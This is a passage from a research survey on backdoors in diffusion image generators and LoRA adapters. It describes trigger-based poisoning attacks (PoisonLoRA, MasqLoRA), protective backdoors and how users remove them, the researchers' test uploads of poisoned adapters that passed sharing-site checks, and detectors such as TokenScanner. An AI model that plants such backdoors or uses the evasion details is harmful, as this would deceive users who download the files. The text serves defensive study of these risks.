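For example, the company may want the model to generate a rabbit in place of a protected dog. The behaviour loss trains the model so that its noise estimate for "a sks dog on the beach" matches a clean model's estimate for "a rabbit on the beach", where "sks" is a rare token that DreamBooth users often choose as an identifier. The prior loss keeps the estimate for "a dog on the beach" close to the clean model's. The retention loss is the ordinary training loss on the protected photographs, paired with the caption the company expects the user to choose.

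The company trains the model on photographs of the protected dog, so the model has little left to learn from them. If a user then trains it on these photographs, the gradients are small, the weights change only slightly and the backdoor stays in place. Unprotected photographs produce larger gradients, which overwrite the backdoor. In a test of the separate losses, DINO similarity to the protected subject was 0.94 without the retention loss and 0.77 with it. A drawback is that the public model may store some of a protected person's appearance, because the company has to train it on the photographs it wants to protect.

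In the main comparison, personalizing a clean model gave a similarity of 0.837 to the protected subject. The replacement backdoor lowered this to 0.298. It did not reduce similarity for unprotected subjects of the same class (0.783, compared with 0.745 for the clean model), but the warning-mark version lowered it to 0.538, so that version also worsened results for legitimate users. When Liu and colleagues protected five faces at once, similarity fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55.

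### Editing an adapter before release

A creator may want to share a portrait adapter without letting others use it for nude or violent pictures. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hosting platform edit the adapter at the creator's request. The paper assumes that the platform is trustworthy but has none of the training images, and that the attacker can obtain only the edited file.

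The method is almost PoisonLoRA's task injection in reverse. PoisonLoRA makes a secret word act like a forbidden one, while LoRAShield makes an unwanted word act like a harmless one. If f is the text vector of the unwanted word, h that of a harmless one, D the original correction and D′ the edited one, the program minimizes

‖(W + s·D′)f − (W + s·D)h‖² + η·‖D′ − D‖²

The second term, weighted by η, limits the change to the adapter. A language model supplies synonyms for the unwanted word and opposites to replace it with. As in PoisonLoRA, the program also trains against small changes in the weights, here so that the edit covers related wording.

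Editing one adapter took 12 to 18 seconds and about 0.23 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues tested two style adapters on three base models, using prompts for nudity. An automatic detector flagged 28% to 74% of pictures from the original adapters and 2% to 13% of those from the edited ones. A manual check showed that many of the flagged pictures from the edited adapters were false alarms. The edit changed ordinary pictures less than choosing new starting noise did.

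Chen and colleagues present LoRAShield as concept erasure, which means removing a model's ability to draw something. This term fits better than "backdoor" because a backdoor's output depends on a trigger. A red teapot, for example, appears almost only when the prompt contains a censored word, whereas an edited portrait adapter produces clothed people whether or not the prompt asks for nudity. An undisclosed edit could still mislead users, because they would not know about the limitation.

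### Users who try to get around the restriction

A restriction has to work against someone who knows about it and wants to remove it. The easiest way to try is to reword the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that their embedding still blocked 89% to 95% of pictures when the prompt contained a misspelled censored word. It also blocked many unlisted synonyms, though less reliably as their meaning became more distant. When they tested automated searches for substitute words, some produced the forbidden content but lost the personalized subject. For example, the picture might show a fire but not the personalized tower.

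LoRAShield also kept nudity well below the original adapter's level in four tests with prompts written to evade safety measures. It still worked at scale factors of 0.4 and above, and when Chen and colleagues combined the edited adapter with others. Some of those combinations are weak tests, because the unedited adapter produced nudity in only 6% of pictures.

PersGuard was much more sensitive to wording. The table gives DINO similarity to the protected subject, so a lower score means better protection. SimAC, an alternative defence, adds faint noise to the photographs before the owner publishes them.

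| Protection | Expected captions and photographs | Different captions | Photographs the company had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PersGuard | 0.242 | 0.782 | 0.880 |
| PersGuard trained on varied captions | 0.368 | 0.526 | 0.557 |
| SimAC | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.884 |

The basic version offers little protection if the user chooses a different identifier, class noun and caption. Training on varied captions helps considerably, but it somewhat weakens protection when the user makes the expected choices. Liu and colleagues say the version trained on varied captions protects best in all three settings, but by this measure SimAC does better when only the captions differ.

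Retraining is a harder test, and none of the three papers examines it fully. Wu and colleagues continued training the protected embedding on its own harmless pictures, which barely weakened the censorship. They say the gradients are small because the embedding already fits those pictures, and Liu and colleagues explain the retention loss in a similar way. Wu and colleagues did not test a new embedding trained from scratch because they assume users can't make one, which is a weak assumption for a landmark or a celebrity.

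PersGuard's users trained for only 50 steps, whereas Ruiz and colleagues used about 1,000 for DreamBooth. The backdoor worked about as well when users trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole network, but textual inversion largely avoided it, with a similarity of 0.657 compared with 0.795 on a clean model. Liu and colleagues think this is because the protection is in the network's weights, which textual inversion does not change. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining against LoRAShield.

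*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) provides the best evidence on deliberate removal, though it studied a related protection, for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Artists add faint noise to their pictures, and the provider trains the model's image encoder and decoder to turn such pictures into a high-contrast pattern, so that nobody can edit them properly. Kang and colleagues removed the protection by retraining the encoder to reproduce the original pictures, which took one pass through 73 paintings.

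They also built a version that was harder to remove by simulating long removal attempts during training and penalizing any loss of protection afterwards. It survived 20 passes, but the model reproduced unprotected pictures less accurately. Kang and colleagues call this "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

Users can defeat PersGuard completely by going back to an unprotected model, as Liu and colleagues admit. They expect most people to use the official version for convenience, but clean copies of the Stable Diffusion models they tested are already public. Kang and colleagues likewise assume that nobody has clean weights for the parts they change. Such protection therefore makes sense only for a new model whose provider never releases an unprotected version.

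*GoodDiffusion* (2026), which restricts a whole model rather than particular content, has the same problem, because anyone can use the original model instead. Its versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 produce good pictures only if the prompt contains an authorized phrase. Without the phrase, FID was above 280.

The censored embedding has an advantage here because it is meant to work with an unrestricted base model. It still blocked 96% of pictures after Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on sexual images. Its owner, like the owner of an adapter edited with LoRAShield, only has to keep unprotected copies of the small file out of circulation, which is realistic for a new file but not for one that people have already downloaded.

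### What public disclosure changes

If the owner discloses on an embedding's page that prompts about fire produce a teapot, users are no longer deceived, so the embedding does not contain a backdoor in the sense used here. Researchers may still call it a protective backdoor. A vague notice such as "includes safety features" would not be enough disclosure.

Such openness should do little to weaken Wu and colleagues' method, which held up fairly well against users who knew the censored words. It is a bigger problem for PersGuard, because a notice would also warn abusers, who could then choose another model. Liu and colleagues present the backdoor's stealthiness as an advantage, but also call for "transparent disclosure policies" and verified protection requests. A public list of protected people could invade their privacy, but the company could disclose the kind of protection and its effects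 without naming anyone.

A restriction can be unfair even when it is disclosed. A creator who limits a portrait adapter of herself restricts one file, which others can decline to use. A company that changes a widely used base model at a government's request affects far more people, and could block satire of a minister as easily as fake nude pictures. Verification can show who made the request, but someone still has to decide whether to grant it. Kang and colleagues point out that everyone who uses their protected model gets less accurate pictures, including people who never asked for protection.

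The people a backdoor is meant to protect need honest information about how well it works. Kang and colleagues argue that someone who relies on an exaggerated guarantee is worse off than someone who knows the protection is fragile. For instance, a person who believes image generators can't learn their face might publish more photographs. Kang and colleagues also warn that training a protection to resist removal is dual-use, because an attacker could use the same method to make a malicious backdoor harder to remove.

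A model can also lose its disclosure if someone merges a protected checkpoint with another and uploads the result under a new description. The restriction may survive the merge, and users would then get unexpected pictures even if nobody meant to deceive them.

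## How large the risk is on Civitai and Hugging Face

Laboratory attacks show what a malicious file can do, but the danger to the public depends on how people find, check and use files on sharing sites. Chen and colleagues describe adapters as a software supply chain, because users build on files from strangers and then pass on the results. For backdoors to be a serious risk in this chain, six things have to be true:

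1. Many people load files that strangers have made.
2. A file can carry a hidden behaviour.
3. Previews, descriptions and ratings do not reveal it.
4. Sites do not inspect the weights for it.
5. Someone types the trigger, either by chance or because they know it.
6. Someone gains enough from planting the backdoor to make the effort worthwhile.

The attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL leave little doubt that a file can carry a hidden behaviour. There is also good evidence that people load strangers' files and that routine scans miss behaviour stored in weights. The evidence that anyone would profit from such an attack is much weaker.

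### How many people load files from strangers

The best figures for Civitai come from its *2024 Transparency Report*. In 2024, people downloaded 291.4 million files from the site and made 320,300 new ones public. They also trained 445,600 LoRA adapters there and created 599.6 million images and videos with its online generator. The figures are two years old, and the totals for downloads and uploads do not separate adapters from checkpoints and other files.

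Runpod quotes a Civitai engineer's figure of 868,069 adapters trained in one month. This much-repeated figure is doubtful because it is almost twice Civitai's training total for all of 2024 and 23 times that year's monthly average. Training may have grown very quickly after 2024, or the engineer may have counted something else, such as unfinished training runs, so Civitai's annual total is the safer figure.

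Checkpoints probably make up a substantial part of the downloads. Civitai reports that its 2024 downloads totaled 194 petabytes, or about 666 MB per download, while a LoRA adapter is usually 2 to 200 MB. If checkpoints averaged 4 GB and all other files 100 MB, about one download in seven would have been a checkpoint.

Popularity varies enormously, as the download counts that Chen and colleagues collected from Civitai and Liblib show:

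| File | Type | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper | Checkpoint | 1.4 million |
| majicMIX | Checkpoint | 1.1 million |
| Oil-painting style | Adapter | 1.1 million |
| epiCRealism | Checkpoint | 779,800 |
| Anime character style | Adapter | 211,100 |
| 3D-rendering style | Adapter | 8,100 |
| UnfazedMajina | Checkpoint | 351 |
| Style of a fantasy illustrator | Adapter | 220 |

Chen and colleagues chose these files as popular examples, but two have fewer than 400 downloads. Most attackers who upload a file under an unknown name should therefore expect few downloads.

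An attack also has to work on the base models people use. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large, unnamed hosting platform. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Among adapters with an identifiable base model, 68.7% were for FLUX, 18.5% for SDXL and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chen and colleagues tested PoisonLoRA only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 variants, and MasqLoRA mostly failed on FLUX. The strongest evidence for single-adapter attacks therefore applies to less than a quarter of the surveyed adapters whose base model is known.

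*What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of how to audit shared image generators, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base model for Civitai's adapters. But Chen and colleagues counted only 261 new adapters for it on Liblib in a month in the summer of 2025. Many people can still download files of the vulnerable kind, but creators seem to be moving to newer base models.

### What a file's page reveals

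The creator of a file writes its description and chooses its preview pictures. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that moderators also rely heavily on this material. An attacker can show pictures made without the trigger, which are genuine examples of the advertised style.

Adapters can also contain a record of their training, which can include the most frequent words in the captions, but this record is often missing. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of adapters had a detailed record. Another 45% came from a program that stores little more than the base model, the number of training steps and one activation word. An attacker can also delete or rewrite the record.

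Activation words also reveal little about an adapter. *What Lurks Within?* reports that their quality varies greatly on Civitai and that many are made-up strings. A strange word on an adapter's page is therefore no reason for suspicion, and a moderator has no obvious list of other words to try.

Ratings and comments are more useful because they come from people who have used the file. They could expose a backdoor that often puts something ugly or unexpected in pictures, but are unlikely to expose one with a secret trigger. Ordinary users never see that kind work, so they may give the adapter five stars in good faith.

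### What the sites scan

The automated checks that Hugging Face and Civitai document look mainly for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds a problem. It also lists the software that each pickle file tries to import. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the security company JFrog also checks model files and tries to distinguish malicious code from harmless code.

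Civitai has a similar tool. Its developer page *ModelClamScan* documents a function that runs ClamAV on a model file, but this does not prove that Civitai scans every upload with it.

These checks matter because a pickle file is in effect a small program for rebuilding saved data. It can make Python import a function and call it with arguments that the file's creator chose. Harmless files use this to rebuild the model's weight arrays, but a malicious one can start another program on the user's computer as soon as the file loads.

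A safetensors file stores only data. Its header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array, and the numbers follow. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot hide one among the weights.

A backdoor requires changing only the values of an adapter's weights, so a poisoned adapter can have the same header as a clean one. Both are valid safetensors files, and neither contains anything that an antivirus program would recognize as malicious.

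The smaller sharing site Arc en Ciel has a stricter policy on file formats. It does not directly deliver files that could contain pickle code, checks that each file has the structure its format requires, and blocks downloads until a scan comes back clean. These rules protect the user's computer well, but a backdoored safetensors file would satisfy all of them.

Sites also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. Chen and colleagues report that Civitai and Liblib compare hashes to find reposted files. A poisoned copy has different weights from the original, so its hash does not match. A new checkpoint or merge may have no original to compare against.

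The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends several precautions, including checking who published a model, comparing its hash with the original source, choosing safetensors and running the first test in an isolated environment. Comparing hashes would reveal that someone had altered the file on its way to the user, but would not detect a backdoor planted by the original publisher. An isolated environment protects passwords and other files, but does not change which images the model generates.

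Trail of Bits warned in 2025 that people who download models from public sites have little or no protection against malicious files, although several scanners exist. Switching entirely to safetensors would remove much of the risk from malicious code, but it would give a site no defence against backdoors.

Human moderators have limited time to fill the gap. At the end of 2024, Civitai had 22 employees, of whom about nine handled moderation, community work and content creation. That year, the site acted on 338,500 of 586,800 reports and removed 4,500 models, which it puts at 1.4% of those published. It says it removed them because they broke rules, duplicated other uploads, or used the likeness of someone who requested removal. These categories do not show whether any removed model had a backdoor.

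Moderators also cannot safely test for every kind of hidden content. Africa and colleagues note that generating pictures to check for child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal. Checking a model's output is therefore not an acceptable routine test for this material, even if moderators suspect which words would trigger it.

### What the PoisonLoRA uploads tested

Chen and colleagues tested the checks on Civitai and Liblib by uploading poisoned adapters. Both sites accepted all the files without flagging them. When the researchers ran the adapters in the sites' online generators, the hidden logo and web link appeared much as they had in the laboratory.

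Chen and colleagues kept the poisoned adapters private and deleted them right after the experiments, so no other user could download them. This precaution limits what the test can show, because sites may check public files more closely and nobody except the researchers could report anything odd. They say they do not claim that the files would survive later scans, moderator review or user complaints.

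They also tested only logos and links on the sites because, they say, testing sexual or bloody pictures would have violated the sites' policies. The uploads therefore do not show that a secret word would get forbidden pictures past an online generator's checks. Such a word can avoid a prompt filter, but a filter on finished images could still catch the result.

In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues tested whether people would download a copy of a popular adapter from an unknown account. They uploaded harmless look-alikes, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. They then deleted these files too, to avoid drawing attention from the originals.

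This makes it plausible that a poisoned copy could find its first users quickly, but does not establish that it would become popular. Civitai averaged about 800,000 downloads a day in 2024, and the oil-painting adapter in the table has over a million in total. The trial was also too short to show whether the original creators would have complained about the copies, which they have good reason to do if they charge for their own versions. Chen and colleagues call the trial supportive case-study evidence and do not claim that every such file would grow in popularity.

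Researchers reported the problem to Civitai and Liblib twice. When their paper appeared in November 2026, both sites had acknowledged the findings but given no detailed plans for a fix. Either site could have made changes without announcing them.

### Who would type the trigger

For a backdoor aimed at unsuspecting users, the expected number of affected pictures is roughly

N · m · p · a

where N is the number of people who use the file, m is the number of pictures each of them makes, p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and a is the attack success rate. Suppose each person makes 50 pictures, one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the attack succeeds 93% of the time, as PoisonLoRA's web link did on average. With 100 users, the target would appear in about 23 pictures. With 1.1 million, it would appear in about 256,000.

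The values of m and p are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on an adapter's popularity. A common trigger in a popular file can affect many people, although the backdoor is hard to keep hidden for long if its target is conspicuous. If only one in a thousand of those 256,000 pictures led to a comment, the adapter's page would have about 256 complaints.

If a backdoor adds a logo to sports shirts, users might see it hundreds of times and never mention it, because it looks normal. Hidden advertising is therefore the kind of backdoor most likely to last in a popular adapter, though each picture does little harm.

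Ordinary users will almost never enter a secret trigger word, so the number of downloads hardly matters. A single person who knows the word can misuse the file, provided the site accepts it and lets that person run it.

The type of file also affects who is exposed. A backdoor in a checkpoint would stay active even if a user added a harmless adapter, unless the adapter masked it. DreamShaper's numbers show how far a successful checkpoint can spread, but an attacker would first have to make a model that people preferred to established ones, or persuade them to download an altered copy.

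Merges are harder to trace. Chen and colleagues cite a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results. Some of these may only mention merging, but the practice appears to be common. A person who uploads a merge may not know that one of its components was poisoned.

Textual inversion files pose a smaller risk, because anyone who opens one can read its trigger. A new token is a little harder to spot in a complete model folder on Hugging Face, but comparing the model's vocabulary with that of the original would reveal it.

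### Who would gain

Chen and colleagues suggest several motives. A company could promote its brand, a fraudster could put web links in pictures, or a creator could sell the secret word that produces prohibited content. All are possible, but the experiments measure only whether the hidden content appears, not whether anyone would make money from it.

People cannot click on a web link inside a picture, so they would have to type the address themselves. Chen and colleagues also imagine an adapter for the style of a popular video game that adds a QR code promising free in-game currency. Players could scan the code more easily, but the researchers did not test whether it would work or whether players would trust it. Fraudsters already have email and social media, which reach far more people with less technical effort.

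A brand's reputation would suffer if someone traced the logo to the company, but a fan or a paid promoter might still take the risk. Political propaganda could be a stronger motive, since its sponsor might care more about influence than money, but no one has tested whether adding a face or symbol to other people's pictures changes anyone's opinion.

The motive for selling a secret word depends on what people can get openly. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found that the not-safe-for-work share of content on Civitai rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024, so few people would have paid for a hidden way to make ordinary sexual pictures.

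Stricter rules could change this, because creators now have more reason to disguise prohibited models to keep them on Civitai's main site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai moved all its mature content to a separate address, civitai.red, in April 2026.

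So far, moving banned models to another site has been easier than hiding a second behaviour in an innocent-looking adapter. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organized to save the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face.

### Suspicious files and missing reports

Researchers made the backdoored files used in the attack experiments. Chen and colleagues argue that the threat is urgent, but they cite no case of anyone else spreading a backdoored image adapter.

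The survey by Africa and colleagues comes closest to a count of suspicious files. They examined 13,224 adapters with detailed training records and looked for four practices that they associate with backdoors:

| Practice | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Training the text encoder | 49.5% |
| A rare activation word | 12.4% |
| A rare activation word on only a minority of training images | 1.9% |
| Regularization or prior preservation | 1.6% |
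| A rare activation word combined with regularization | 0.2% |

The last row represents 22 adapters. Africa and colleagues conclude that this overt kind of backdoor is rare in their sample. Even 22 may be an overcount, because combining a rare word with prior preservation is the standard DreamBooth recipe, which Ruiz and colleagues recommend for harmless subjects. These adapters may well produce ordinary likenesses of subjects such as a pet dog.

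The survey could also miss real backdoors. MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA's trained copies use common words as triggers, so they would not match the combination in the last row. PoisonLoRA makes its edited copies by changing weights after training, so the original training record would not show the edit. The count of 22 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of backdoored adapters.

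A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist, because the sites' standard checks would not find them. Victims might also blame a strange picture on the image generator, which produces strange pictures even without a backdoor. If one in 10,000 files published on Civitai in 2024 contained a backdoor, there would be about 32 of them. A sample of 13,224 files would contain only one or two, and finding those would require a test that works without knowing the trigger.

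The lack of reports is a reason to doubt that conspicuous backdoors are widespread. If a very popular adapter regularly added web links to pictures, someone would probably have complained, and other users could have repeated the test. But a backdoor triggered by a secret word in an obscure adapter could remain unknown indefinitely, so there is little basis for estimating how many such backdoors exist.

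### Harms already on the sites

Openly abusive models are a much larger documented problem. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* cites an analysis of 221,304 files on Civitai, of which 33,804 (15.3%) were flagged for targeting real people. Some of those models were never used for abuse, but the count is still far higher than the 22 ambiguous adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues.

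*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) covered 87,000 models and 2 million images. It found many deepfakes (fake pictures of real people), which were often sexual and often targeted celebrities. Models and images that were not safe for work received significantly more engagement than others, and creators of abusive content were more central in Civitai's social network.

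These creators didn't need backdoors, because their adapters did what the pages advertised and the site's search and recommendations could help people find them. The main victims were the people shown in the pictures without their consent, whereas the victim of a backdoor is often the person who downloaded the file.

Even an adapter made for a harmless purpose can produce harmful images. In their LoRAShield study, Chen and colleagues generated sexual images with a Civitai adapter for celebrity portraits by choosing a suitable prompt. Its creator had not hidden anything in it. Someone who wants such pictures can often use a file like this without buying a secret word or training a poisoned copy.

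Moderators can usually find openly advertised deepfake adapters more easily than backdoored ones, because creators have to name or show the person to attract users. Before 2025, deepfake adapters were hard to remove from Civitai partly because its rules allowed many of them. The rules may clearly prohibit a backdoor's hidden behaviour, but moderators have no sign that it is there. It is still reasonable to spend most moderation time on known abuse, because there is much more evidence that it causes harm.

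Banned models have moved to Hugging Face, which also shows how little a takedown can achieve once people have downloaded a file. If Civitai deleted a backdoored adapter, nobody could load it in Civitai's online generator any more, but copies would remain on other sites and private computers. Merges that contained the adapter would have different names and hashes. Civitai could warn the people who had downloaded the original, but it might not be able to identify everyone who had received it in a merge.

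## Detecting a backdoored adapter

Defences against backdoored adapters can check files or prompts. A file check tests whether an adapter contains a backdoor before anyone uses it. A prompt check tests whether the text someone has just typed is activating one. Sharing sites mainly need file checks, because they decide what to publish, while an online generator can use both. A prompt check cannot show that a file is safe, because even if "a dog on a beach" passes, the adapter may still respond to a word that nobody has typed yet.

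The obvious way to check a file is to load it, generate pictures from many prompts and look for anything odd. If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n test prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger is a common word that appears in one prompt in 200, 100 test prompts have a 39% chance of including it. A rare word is much less likely to turn up. If each test prompt consists of ten tokens picked at random from the 49,408 in Stable Diffusion 1.5's vocabulary, even 1,000 prompts have only an 18% chance of including a particular token. Testing every token in order is slow too. At 2.9 seconds per picture, the speed that Li and colleagues measured for SDXL, one picture per token would take 40 hours for each adapter, and one per two-token sequence would take 224 years. The tester also has to notice the target, which is easy if it is a bloody scene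 but hard if it is a small logo on a shirt.

Test prompts work much better when they resemble the trigger. Lelle added short phrases to the start of messages to language-model adapters and measured how much the answers changed. When some phrases shared tokens with the trigger, the test separated 34 backdoored and clean adapters perfectly. With no shared tokens, it still detected 83–87% of the backdoored ones with no false alarms, partly because these backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. But when the trigger was a phrase of common English words, one of the test's two statistics failed completely. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that any of the chosen phrases resemble it.

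### Three earlier ways to check a file

Lyu and colleagues propose a check for adapters like their own MasqLoRA, in which "car" produces a car and "cool car" a cat. A program measures the similarity of the two phrases in the base model, measures it again with the adapter loaded, and calculates

drop = cos_base("car", "cool car") − cos_adapter("car", "cool car")

A benign car adapter should move both phrases in roughly the same way, so the drop in similarity stays small. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoored adapter's similarity fell sharply at the word "cool", in both the text encoder and the denoising network, while a benign adapter stayed close to the base model. The probe needs no images, so a program could run it on thousands of adjectives.

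However, Lyu and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates. The probe also measures almost exactly what their attack's contrastive loss changes, so it would probably do worse on other attacks. PoisonLoRA, for example, does not change the text encoder, so no collapse can occur in it. The tester also has to guess what kind of trigger to look for. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to choose common words that go with the adapter's subject, which is plausible if the trigger is meant to deceive users but not if it is meant to be a secret key.

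PEFTGuard (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2025) is a classifier that labels an adapter benign or poisoned based on its weights. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 benign and 200 PoisonLoRA adapters. They tested it on 100 adapters, half of them benign, with targets from the training set, and on another 100 with new targets. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

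| Attention weights used | Accuracy, known targets | False alarms | Accuracy, unseen targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 82% | 36% | 68% | 64% |
| Query and key | 84% | 32% | 78% | 44% |
| Key and value | 76% | 48% | 62% | 76% |
| Query and value | 84% | 32% | 72% | 56% |
| Key only | 84% | 32% | 78% | 44% |
| Value only | 84% | 32% | 74% | 52% |
| Query only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

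Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably evade PEFTGuard by choosing a new target, but their results point to a different weakness, false positives. In every setting except the one using query weights alone, PEFTGuard caught all the poisoned adapters, including those with unseen targets, but also flagged a third to three quarters of the benign ones. With query weights alone, it labelled every adapter benign. This makes sense because the prompt enters through the keys and values, so a backdoor triggered by a word is more likely to leave traces there.

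A third approach searches for the words that bring out what an adapter has learned. Sharma, Tan and colleagues proposed it in *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark* (2025), as a way to discover hidden concepts in general. Chen and colleagues adapted the search to PoisonLoRA. Their program starts with 20 prompts of up to three words, scores them, keeps the best, and alters and recombines these for 200 generations. The score is

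F = tanh(−α·D_adapter + β·(1 − S) + γ·D_base)

D_adapter is the variety among the adapter's pictures for a prompt, D_base is the variety among the base model's pictures, and S is the similarity between the two sets. α, β and γ are the weights of the three terms. A prompt scores well if the adapter's pictures all show the same thing while the base model's pictures vary and differ from the adapter's.

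This search generates ten pictures with each model for every prompt, or up to 80,000 in all. It took over 24 hours on an A800, a data-centre processor, and found neither of the two triggers that Chen and colleagues tested. It did produce a useful clue for the adapter with the hidden web link, where the best prompt gave pictures with broken blocks of text that resembled a link. For the adapter with the hidden logo, the best prompt gave pictures of people in casual street clothes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a trace of the sportswear trigger. That is weak evidence, since many ordinary pictures show such clothes. They also report no search on a clean adapter. A clean style adapter might score just as well, because it too produces consistent pictures that differ from the base model's.

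*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* describes a way to reduce the computation the search needs. The search first scores prompts by how strongly they align with the directions that the adapter's low-rank matrices respond to, which doesn't require generating images. It then generates images for only a short list of prompts and checks whether those images are consistent and clearly different from the base model's.

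### Why weights alone can mislead

Results from language models suggest that an adapter's weights can reliably reveal a backdoor under the right conditions. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of an adapter's query, key, value and output matrices. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers correctly labelled every unseen test adapter in three families of language models.

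Lelle's results are a reason not to expect this everywhere. One statistic, the variation in the size of the weight changes across an adapter's matrices, separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC was only 0.65 on a model with 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The right threshold also depended on rank. One set for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

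A summary of the weights can also omit the relevant part. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of adapters' weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. One table in the summary was empty because it covered feed-forward layers, which these adapters didn't change. When the same language model was given a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

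### How TokenScanner finds a trigger

In *TOKENSCANNER*, Liu and Zhang (2026) combine the two kinds of check. Their program reads the weights and measures how strongly they respond to each word in the vocabulary. It needs no pictures, no examples of backdoored adapters and no knowledge of the trigger.

The method relies on the trace that repeated training on one word leaves in the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. Suppose n training captions contain the trigger. Its text vector in caption i is

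hᵢ = h̄ + eᵢ

where h̄ is the part that stays the same across captions and eᵢ is the part that depends on the surrounding words. With plain gradient descent, caption i changes the matrix by −η·δᵢ·hᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The changes add up to

ΔW ≈ −η·(Σδᵢ)·h̄ᵀ − η·Σδᵢeᵢᵀ

If the surrounding words vary, the second sum should stay small because its terms point in different directions. The adapter's response to any token w, with text vector h(w), is then roughly

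ΔW·h(w) ≈ −η·(Σδᵢ)·(h̄·h(w))

The overlap that makes DreamBooth damage neighbouring prompts helps the defender here. If the overlap h̄·h(w) is 0.9 for the trigger, 0.6 for a related word and 0.1 for an unrelated one, their responses are in the ratio 9 : 6 : 1. The sum of the gradients also tends to grow with n. Using one example of each attack, Liu and Zhang varied the share of training captions that contained the trigger, and the trigger generally ranked higher as the share rose.

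The derivation is a simplification, since LoRA trains A and B instead of ΔW itself, and it assumes that the gradients don't cancel. It also doesn't cover PoisonLoRA's edited copies, which involve no training captions. But the equation for that edit implies a similar trace. If u is the secret word's vector, f the forbidden word's, and D and D′ the original and edited corrections, a perfect edit at scale s requires

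s·D′u = W(f − u) + s·Df

The edited adapter's response to the secret word must therefore include W(f − u), which is large if the two words have little in common.

Benign adapters also respond strongly to some words, because an activation word can appear in every training caption. A strong response is therefore not enough to identify a backdoor, and a detection program has to check whether the whole pattern of responses is unusual.

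It first places each of the 49,408 tokens in four templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing". For every token it calculates

‖ΔW_K·h‖ · ‖ΔW_V·h‖

in each cross-attention layer, and takes the median over layers and templates as the token's score. The key part reflects how the adapter changes where the word acts in the picture, and the value part what the word contributes there. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the program separately measures how far each token's vector moves when the adapter is loaded.

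The program then turns the token scores into a score for the file. For the denoising network, this is the sum of the five highest token scores divided by the sum of the 20 highest. The result is 0.25 if all 20 are equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five tokens score 10 and the other 15 score 1. The program adds up five scores because a trigger such as "fashion" can also raise the scores of related tokens such as "fashionable". For the text encoder, it uses the largest shift of any token.

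Finally, the program compares the file with benign reference adapters that change the same parts of the generator. Liu and Zhang used 140 public adapters and trained 60 more, because few public ones change only the text encoder. The program converts each score to a percentile among the reference adapters and uses the higher percentile if an adapter changes both parts. It flags files at or above the 90th percentile. Once the model and stored vectors are ready, a scan on Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 0.4 seconds, or 3.4 seconds if it includes the text encoder.

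### Results on 1,680 adapters

Liu and Zhang tested the program on 840 backdoored adapters, 120 for each of seven settings, and on 840 popular adapters from sharing sites. Besides MasqLoRA, PoisonLoRA and VillanDiffusion, they included two versions of Rickrolling, an older attack that uses look-alike letters from other alphabets as triggers. Rickrolling originally altered a whole text encoder, so they converted it to LoRA.

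| Attack | Part changed | Detected | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects | Both | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, styles | Both | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, trained copies | Denoising network | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, edited copies | Denoising network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
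| Rickrolling, both versions | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

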